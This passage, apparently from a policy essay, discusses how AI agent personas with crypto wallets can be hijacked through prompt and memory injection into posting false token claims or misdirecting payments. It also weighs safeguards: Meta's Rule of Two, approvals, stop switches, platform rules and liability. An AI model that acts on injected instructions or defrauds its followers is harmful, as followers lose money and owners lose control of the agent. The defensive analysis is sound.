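The cap does not limit how much other people lose because of the agent's posts. Suppose an attacker owns 200,000 FROG and tricks the agent into posting that half the supply will disappear on Friday. The pool again starts with 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000. Followers spend $100,000, which raises the price from 10 cents to 40 cents. The attacker then sells all 200,000 FROG for about $57,100, when they would have sold for about $16,700 before the post. If the followers sell afterwards, they get back about $59,500 and lose $40,500.

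The agent has spent nothing from its wallet, yet the followers have lost nearly seven times the $6,000 that could have been stolen from it. A limit on how often the agent posts wouldn't have helped either, because a single post caused the loss.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test of when an agent needs supervision. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

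- A: It processes untrustworthy input.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable check.

To steal something through prompt injection, an attacker has to get text into the agent, reach something valuable through it, and get the result out. The rule prevents this by removing a property that one of these steps depends on. Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. The owner could let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it write to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

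The FROG agent has all three. It reads public replies from strangers (A), holds a wallet key and remembers private Telegram chats (B), and can post and pay (C). Under the rule, it needs supervision, and so does almost any public persona with a wallet.

The operator could instead split the agent in two. One half would talk to strangers but have no access to the wallet or private chats, so it would have only A and C. The other would trade from the wallet but read only trusted data, so it would have only B and C. The persona could then no longer pay a follower who asks for money, or trade on what people are saying on X.

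The two halves must not share an unfiltered memory. Meta applies the rule to one session and treats a fresh context window as a new start, but in the attack from Discord to X, the runtime stored the false record in one conversation and loaded it into another. A trading agent that searches strangers' messages has property A even if strangers can't write to it directly. Meta's example of a coding agent suggests filtering all of the model's input by author, which requires the labels described above.

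Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against spam or the agent's own mistakes. The rule also leaves out misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta counts among the less serious results of prompt injection. That is reasonable for an assistant with one reader, but a false post from a persona with a large following, such as aixbt, could do more damage than a theft.

### Human approval

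An attacker who controls the conversation may be able to fake a confirmation inside it. Patlan and colleagues therefore suggest asking for confirmation of risky actions through a separate channel, such as email or a phone notification. They consider this a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. In their benchmark, GPT-4o completed far fewer ordinary tasks with the confirmation prompt, probably because nobody was there to answer, as also happens when an agent's owner is asleep.

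An owner who is awake may approve requests without reading them, which Meta also warns about. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, the owner spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. The owner could check only payments above $500, but an attacker could then send four payments of $500 and reach the $2,000 daily cap without triggering an approval request. Approval for large payments works best with a cap on the daily total.

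The request should show the amount and the full address from the transaction itself, not from the model's description of it. In the attack from Discord to X, an owner who saw only "Send 0.001 ether to Bob?" would probably have approved the payment, even though the address was the attacker's.

OpenClaw recommends that the agent draft messages for the owner to approve before they go out. Approval can stop a post the owner recognises as false or harmful, but not one the owner likes. Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts, and the account still endorsed GOAT.

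### Posting limits and a single stop control

elizaOS's *Twitter / X Plugin* waits 90 to 180 minutes between posts by default, so one persona publishes 8 to 16 posts a day. An operator with twenty personas could still publish 160 to 320 a day. The plugin also answers mentions by default, and the only limits documented for replies are X's own. Replies can far outnumber posts, as they do for aixbt.

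Limits on conversations may matter more than limits on posts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when its messages were slower and shorter. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, fraud was less successful when conversations were shorter. An operator could set similar limits on conversations with strangers to reduce the harm a hijacked agent could do. But an agent that stops after a few messages would also leave some complicated questions unanswered.

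When something goes wrong, an operator needs to be able to stop the agent on every channel at once. If an attacker plants a false memory through Discord and the operator disconnects only Discord, the agent may still act on that memory when it uses X. The stop control should be a switch outside the model, since a model that an attacker has misled may not obey a message telling it to stop.

Shutting down a single runtime stops all its connectors, but may leave other things active. A trader with an allowance from the wallet can still use it, and a thief with a copied key can still spend. According to OpenClaw, an agent can create scheduled jobs that continue after the original conversation ends, so the operator should cancel these before restarting the agent. Giving the agent separate accounts makes it easier to revoke its access without locking the owner out of their own. The main drawback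 of a single switch is that it also interrupts channels that were working properly, and may leave the agent's investments unattended while prices fall.

### What elizaOS and OpenClaw offer by default

The table compares settings documented in May 2026. The elizaOS entry on payments comes from elizaOS's *EVM Plugin*, which covers wallets on Ethereum and compatible blockchains.

| | elizaOS | OpenClaw |
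|---|---|---|
| Messages from strangers | The X connector answers mentions | The agent ignores direct messages from unknown senders until the owner approves them |
| Memory | Recent messages stay in their room, but searches can cross rooms | All direct messages share one session, although command-line setup separates them by channel and sender |
| Payments and commands | No spending limit, and any action the model selects will execute | Commands run on the owner's computer without approval |
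| Sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer | Not covered in these plugin guides | Off until the owner turns it on |

OpenClaw is stricter about who can reach the agent, but both are permissive once a message gets through. This design suits a private assistant better than a public persona. OpenClaw states that a shared agent is not a security boundary between users who may attack each other, and recommends separate installations for them.

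An agent may need little more than a request to make a payment. In an example in the documentation for elizaOS's wallet plugin, a user asks the agent to send 0.1 ether to an address, and the agent answers that it will do so "right away".

elizaOS shows no confirmation step in this exchange. In its sample code for transfers, the validation step checks only that a wallet key is available, not who is asking or how much they want. Newer versions may be stricter, as the project's August README suggests.

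The documentation is also inconsistent in places. One elizaOS guide lists automatic posting on X as off by default, and another lists it as on. In May, OpenClaw described a built-in scan that blocked dangerous code when an owner installed a plugin, but by September it said there was no such built-in blocking. Owners should therefore check the settings of their installed version.

Owners can also add limits with separate software. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*, NemoClaw restricts which files and internet services an OpenClaw agent can use, and the operator must approve connections to services that aren't on an approved list. Telegram is on the list by default, so these network rules don't control what the agent tells people there.

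### Operators who want the harm

The main objection to all these limits is that they depend on the operator's cooperation. elizaOS publishes its code under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to change it, so an operator can delete a limit. OpenClaw says that operators can disable its strictest controls "by design". Circle's caps don't bind an operator who can enter the emailed code or move the money to another wallet. Someone who sets up an agent to defraud its followers can remove every safeguard in this section.

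The objection is right about such operators, but many failures happen to people who didn't want them. The team behind aixbt did not want to lose $100,000, and operators whose agents are vulnerable to memory injection have no reason to want an attacker to redirect their payments.

Limits that careful operators set on their own agents can also make a malicious operator less effective. In the earlier herding example, twenty agents each bought $1,000 of FROG and raised its price by 44%. If a manipulator had provoked those purchases with fake posts, a cap of $200 per agent would have reduced total purchases to $4,000 and the price rise to about 8%.

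Incentives are a harder problem, because operators have more reason to cap spending than to delay or check posts that attract buyers. An operator loses money when a thief empties the wallet, but followers lose it when a false post moves the market. Safer default settings would help with careless operators, who may never change them. Restraining an operator who profits from the harm requires someone who controls a service the operator needs, such as a social media account or a way to exchange tokens for ordinary money.

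## Limits set by platforms, payment services and law

X can suspend the account that promotes FROG, Telegram can remove the bot that talks to buyers, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze the agent's money. But each company sees only its own part of what the agent does. X has the posts and replies, and Telegram has the group chat. The AI company has its model's inputs and outputs, unless the operator runs an open model. The public ledger shows the token sale but not the seller's name.

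A persona praised a token, a bot answered people who joined its group, and somebody sold tokens after the price rose. Each act looks fairly harmless alone, and the pattern becomes suspicious only when someone can show that one operator was behind all three.

X's developer guidelines allow developers who use its data to match an X account with an identity elsewhere only if the account's holder has expressly agreed. This protects followers, because the FROG agent may not combine a follower's X account with their Telegram chats and wallet without consent. Read literally, the rule also requires an investigator who uses the same data to get a suspected manipulator's permission before linking that person's accounts, though X has separate provisions for research under EU law.

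### What X, Discord and Telegram allow

All three companies let programs run accounts, under different conditions:

| | X | Discord | Telegram |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a program may run an account | Only through the official interface | Only as a separate type of account for bots | As a bot, or through a business customer's personal account |
| Identity | An "Automated" label, the operator's name and a link to an account that a person manages | Pseudonyms allowed, profiles of invented people banned | No impersonation, and no false description of what the bot does |
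| Contact with strangers | Replies and private messages only to people who have invited them | No unsolicited bulk messages | No unsolicited messages |
| Joint activity | No accounts that duplicate one another's purpose or posts | No inflated membership or engagement | No "social growth manipulation" |

X has the most detailed rules. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require X's written approval before anyone runs an AI reply bot. The bot may reply once per interaction, and following an account doesn't count as inviting it to reply. Operators also need a person's consent before making public what that person told them in a private message, which covers the leaks that shared memory can cause.

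Some limits no longer depend on operators' good behaviour. In February 2026, X began blocking automated replies sent through its official API unless the author of the original post had mentioned or quoted the replying account, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026). This block would not stop an elizaOS agent that answers mentions, but its operator would still need X's approval.

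The rules are better at stopping repetition than manipulation. Twenty personas that all recommend FROG would break X's rule on duplicate accounts even if each were labeled. But X treats scheduled posts of cryptocurrency prices as informational if there is no manipulation, and it can't tell from a true post like "FROG is up 44% today" that the agent owns the token and plans to sell.

X also requires developers to delete a user's content within 24 hours of the user removing it. This is hard for an agent with shared memory, because an evaluator may have already turned a post into a fact without recording its source. The operator may then delete the post but leave its contents in the agent's memory.

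Discord forbids people to automate a normal user account and may close the account if it finds out. Discord's *Identity and Authenticity Policy Explainer* (2024) also bans profiles of people who don't exist, and lists stolen or generated profile pictures as a sign of such a profile. A persona with a generated photograph and an invented career as a nurse would break this rule, while one with a cartoon frog as its picture and an invented name would probably count as a pseudonym. Moderators will often have trouble telling a false biography from that of a real person who keeps their details private.

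Telegram requires Mini Apps, which are small programs that open inside the messaging app, to use the TON blockchain for any cryptocurrency functions. It also bars them from promoting tokens on other blockchains or linking to sites that do. If the FROG agent promoted its token through a Mini App, Telegram could remove the app because FROG is on Solana, even if the agent's claims were true. As worded, the rule covers Mini Apps and the bots and channels connected to them, so an agent that only chats in a group seems to fall outside it. The rule also benefits TON more than it protects buyers, who can lose money just as easily on a TON token.

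Telegram's business customers can let a bot reply from their personal account, according to the company's *Bots*. Telegram's terms list six special duties for developers of these bots, including never concealing the bot's activity from the account's owner. None of the six requires anyone to tell the other person in the chat that a bot is replying.

Telegram made automated conversation easier in 2026, while X was restricting it. Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* announces that bots can now respond to other bots, and that users can call a bot into any chat by mentioning it. A guest bot sees only the message that mentions it and the replies to that message, so it can't collect the rest of the conversation. But agents with different owners can now talk to one another directly on Telegram. A bot can also send 30 messages a second for free to people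 who have agreed to receive them, which would let a persona message 20,000 subscribers in about 11 minutes.

### Enforcement on X

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described the operation in posts collected in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026). Most of the accounts were posting about artificial intelligence to attract followers and then paid promotion deals. Bier said 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive, though that figure sounds more like emphasis than measurement.

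The removals came five months after X blocked uninvited replies in its official interface, so the block alone was not enough. The accounts may have got round it, for example by controlling the website as a person would, or X may have taken months to find older accounts.

One spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Bier said X now responds within 12 to 18 hours. If each of the 40 methods worked for 18 hours, the spammer was active for 30 days out of roughly 180. Enforcement of this kind stops a spammer most of the time but doesn't make him quit. It may be less effective against a token promoter, who needs to be active for only one afternoon.

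Bier's posts are also stricter than X's written policy. He said that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" runs counter to X's mission, but in its automation rules X praises AI reply bots for timely help and allows them with approval. An operator with approval can't be sure which position X will take next year.

A month later, X reported a much larger find of about 200,000 accounts, which it called a Chinese bot farm. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, only 200 of them had posted the anti-AI content that made the news. Counts like these show that X is acting, but they don't measure how many automated accounts remain, how many people the removed ones reached, or how many innocent users lost their accounts.

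Platforms' rules still give some control over operators who use open models, because those operators need working accounts. Most of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its agents didn't work.

### Sharing signs of a campaign

Companies can combine what they each see by sharing threat indicators, such as web addresses, IP addresses or account names. The company that discovers a campaign issues the indicators, and the others check for them in their own records. Meta says it shares its findings with other companies and security researchers and publishes indicators in its threat reports. It has reported removing more than 200 hostile networks since 2017, including networks used for spying and organised harassment as well as influence campaigns.

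Suppose X, Discord and Telegram each have a 40% chance of finding a particular campaign within a month, independently of one another. If they alert each other, the chance that all three learn of it is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Without sharing, the chance that all three find it is 6%. But sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent person. That person's chance of losing all three accounts is one in a million if the companies act separately, but about 3% if each acts on the others' flags without checking them. Recipients should therefore treat an indicator as a reason to investigate, even though this is slower.

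A wallet address is an especially useful indicator for agents that promote tokens because it is the same on every platform, but it is easy to replace. An operator can create a new wallet for each persona and use separate web addresses and internet connections for each platform, which leaves nothing to match. Indicators that many people share, such as a university's internet address, can lead investigators to the wrong person.

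Sharing data also reduces privacy, since a company may pass on information about users who don't know they are under suspicion. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a way to deal with false positives. This would help wrongly flagged users, but it would also alert real operators that they had been detected and needed to start again.

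### Identifiers for agents

A platform could ask each agent to identify itself instead of looking for traces that its operator left by accident. X already requires automated accounts to name their operator. An identifier that worked on several platforms could use the same kind of key pair as a cryptocurrency wallet. The platform sends the agent a random number, the agent's software signs it with the private key, and the platform checks the signature against the public key. If an account on X and an account on Discord pass this test with the same key, the same operator probably controls both.

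The test proves only common control. It doesn't identify the operator or show that the agent is honest, and a thief who copies the key can also pass. If anyone can create a key, an operator with a bad reputation can create a new one or use a different key for each of twenty personas. An issuer could check the operator's identity or require a deposit that fraudsters would lose. Either measure would make identifiers harder to replace, but would also exclude some hobbyists.

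Developers have proposed something similar for Ethereum. Marino and Juels describe ERC-8004, "Trustless Agents", as a proposal for a trust layer that would encourage agents to transact on that blockchain. Because it is meant to support transactions, FROG's followers would benefit only if X and Telegram also asked for an agent's identifier and showed it to them.

A common identifier would also make honest operators easier to trace. Someone who runs a news bot in a repressive country might carefully separate it from everything else they do, and using the same identifier on several services would undo that separation. Platforms could reduce this risk by requiring the identifier only for accounts that handle other people's money or promote something their operators own.

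Marino and Juels also propose that wallet providers and exchanges monitor the accounts of known agents and look for signs of agents in other transactions. This could catch some agents whose operators never registered them. But transaction patterns are weak evidence of whether an AI agent is using a wallet, because a program that trades every ten minutes may be an ordinary script, and a person can approve each trade an AI agent makes.

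### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a person, so platforms don't have to identify every program. An issuer, which could be a government office or a private company, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them a cryptographic token. With suitable cryptography, the person can show a platform that they hold a valid token without revealing their name.

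Such a credential would mainly limit the number of accounts. If each person could use theirs for only one account per platform, the operator of twenty personas would need nineteen other people's credentials, and could buy, rent or steal them. The credential also can't show who is typing, because its owner can verify the account once and then hand it to an agent. Schroeder and colleagues suggest periodic re-verification, which would make stolen accounts less useful but wouldn't stop an owner who is willing to re-verify.

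They also suggest a much simpler measure, a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month per account, IntelEye's 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 a month, enough to discourage much spam. Twenty personas would cost $20 a month, which would hardly affect the FROG agent in the earlier example, since it gained about $2,030 from one round of posts. Limits on the number of accounts work against campaigns that need thousands, but a promoter with a small liquidity pool may need only a few.

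Identity checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks raise privacy risks, and that real-name policies endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. They still consider stronger proof of origin among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, and they recommend letting people post anonymously after verification.

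This is a good compromise only if the issuer can't link the credential to the account. A government that can link them has a list of its anonymous critics. Even with perfect cryptography, people who can't get a credential would be unable to post if platforms required one. Platforms should therefore require it only for specific privileges, such as paid promotion or very high posting limits, and leave ordinary speech open to everyone.

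### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues also propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would combine evidence from several sources. Platforms would supply narrowly defined data in a form that protects privacy, and approved researchers would analyse it in a secure environment. Journalists, civil-society groups and whistleblowers would add what they know. For the most serious cross-border cases, an impartial international body would examine the claims and publish a verified report.

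National regulators could use the observatory's reports as evidence when imposing their own penalties, but the observatory itself would not punish anyone. Its most obvious use would be to settle disagreements between published sources, such as how IntelEye got its accounts and how much of the Iranian campaign was run by AI agents.

It would depend on companies that have reasons to withhold data. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can increase the engagement figures that earn a platform revenue. They propose independent audits of bot traffic and commercial pressure, such as excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. Exclusion from an app store is a severe penalty, and a government could easily use it to silence a platform. Publishing audited bot figures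 carries less risk and would at least give advertisers a reason to care about bot traffic.

An observatory is also slow by design. A verified report on a state campaign is still useful six months later because the same state will probably try again, but a report that late would not help someone who had already bought FROG.

### Freezing money and stopping contracts

Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can act faster because they can refuse or freeze a payment directly. Marino and Juels suggest that they also require evidence of human approval for unusual transactions, such as a biometric check in a phone app. An operator couldn't remove this check by changing the agent's code. If a company that made such checks had held aixbt's ether, the team behind aixbt would have had a chance to stop the theft. The check wouldn't prevent the FROG sale, because the operator would approve it.

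They also propose making transactions reversible. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the reversal would have had to happen within about 15 minutes, because the recipient had sold all the tokens by then. A later reversal would have had to take the tokens from people who had bought them in good faith, or recover the money from the recipient. A delay before payments become final would avoid this problem, but would also hold up ordinary trades.

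Marino and Juels also propose stop controls for smart contracts that agents deploy. Whoever writes the contract has to build in the control before deployment. In a simple version, the contract contains the address of someone who may call a stop function. After the call, the contract accepts no more deposits and lets investors withdraw what is left. In Marino and Juels's example of a pyramid scheme, this would stop more victims from joining after the agent itself had shut down.

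Somebody has to hold the key to the stop function. The agent might refuse to use it, and an operator who profits from the scheme has no reason to. An outside company could hold it, but a thief who got hold of the key could halt an honest business. The multi-signature wallets that Marino and Juels recommend, which require several people or trusted agents to sign, could help here as well. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing the key to a thief and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, independently of the others:

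| | Chance that a thief can stop the contract | Chance that nobody can stop it when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three keyholders | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Nothing forces an agent to include a stop function in its smart contracts, and an agent trying to defraud people would leave it out. Companies that give agents tools for deploying contracts could supply only templates with a stop function. This would cover agents whose developers deliberately give them blockchain tools. Marino and Juels warn that other agents may learn to use blockchains by themselves, and these agents could write their own contracts.

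A stop function in the agent's contracts wouldn't have helped FROG's followers either, because the agent harmed them by posting and then selling through a liquidity pool whose contract someone else wrote. Shutting the pool would have prevented everyone who still held the token from selling it there.

### Disclosure and market manipulation

Some laws also require disclosure, including Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's bot disclosure law. How much a disclosure helps readers depends on the information it contains. An "automated" label on each of twenty personas would still let a reader assume they were twenty independent programs, and believe the FROG claim far more than a single source would justify. If the label also named the operator, as X requires, the reader could notice that all the posts came from the same one.

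A reader would not learn from either label that the agent owns FROG. Truth Terminal's followers knew that a language model wrote its posts, and many bought GOAT for that reason. The most useful disclosure for buyers would be what the agent and its operator own and whether they plan to sell. X already has a similar rule, which requires automated accounts that earn commission from links to disclose the relationship.

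Operators who intend to deceive people will ignore these labelling duties, but the duties make a platform's case against them easier to prove. X doesn't have to show that a post about FROG is false if it can show that a program wrote it and the account has no label. However, readers may learn to trust unlabelled accounts more, which would reward the operators who break the rule.

This kind of manipulation is much older than AI agents. Zhang and colleagues based the four market scenarios in *WolfSociety*, including the pump-and-dump scheme, on public cases. In 2022, US authorities brought a case against influencers who had promoted stocks on Discord and Twitter, so investigators have tracked promoters across two platforms before. That case is only a partial guide to the FROG agent, because it doesn't settle how the law treats a joke token, and the people accused had chosen their own words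 and trades.

### Who is liable when the agent chose

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, to analyse AI agents. In agency law, a "principal" gives a task to an "agent", such as an employee or a broker, who agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under their control. A program can't agree to anything in the ordinary sense, so agency law fits AI agents only by analogy. But it still raises the right questions about what the principal authorised, what the agent had to report, and whether the agent could pass the work to someone else.

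Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail site within a few months. The user hasn't told the agent to deceive anyone, but a tenfold return in that time is so hard to earn honestly that the user should expect the agent to look for dishonest ways. Lobstar Wilde's target was a twentyfold return.

The FROG agent could cause the same loss in several ways, and the operator's responsibility differs between them. If the operator told it to praise the token and then sell, the agent was only a tool. If he told it to increase the wallet's balance and it chose the scheme itself, he can truthfully say he never ordered the scheme. If a stranger planted a false memory in the agent, the operator may also be a victim.

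A law that requires proof of intent to deceive is hard to apply when an operator gives an agent a vague instruction, because the operator may not have intended to deceive and the agent may have no intent that a court would recognise. Freeing the operator from liability would still be a mistake, because the operator chose the persona, the wallet and the target, and keeps the profit. If operators were liable only for what they had ordered, their safest course would be to give vague orders and not read the posts. They should be liable for conduct that they could have foreseen and prevented. If someone else planted a memory in the agent, the operator's liability would depend on whether the operator had taken ordinary precautions, such as a spending cap and separate memories. A developer who ships unsafe default settings could reasonably share the liability.

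Platforms already have their own rules on who is responsible for an agent's actions. X holds users ultimately responsible for what happens through their accounts, including the actions of connected applications. Telegram holds developers responsible for everything their bots publish and for anything done with their login details, even if the details were stolen. This is stricter than any test of what the operator intended. But violations usually lead to a suspended account, which doesn't return money that followers have lost. Telegram also disclaims liability for losses and requires developers to cover any claims against it.

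Kolt argues that the standard ways of controlling human agents may not work on AI agents. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, watch their work, or threaten to fire them. An AI agent may act too fast for anyone to watch, and for reasons nobody can interpret. A fine has no obvious effect on a program, so it has to deter a person or a company.

That works only if someone can find them. A penalty deters an operator who thinks only about money if:

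chance of being caught × penalty > profit

The FROG agent made a profit of about $2,030 from the posts. If its operator has a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty of just over $4,060 is enough to deter the posts. If the chance is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $203,000, which few small operators could pay. Kolt therefore pairs liability with visibility, so that others can tell which agents are active and who is behind them. Higher penalties do little to protect followers while operators can stay anonymous. Even modest penalties would be effective if a record connected an agent's accounts and wallet to a responsible person.
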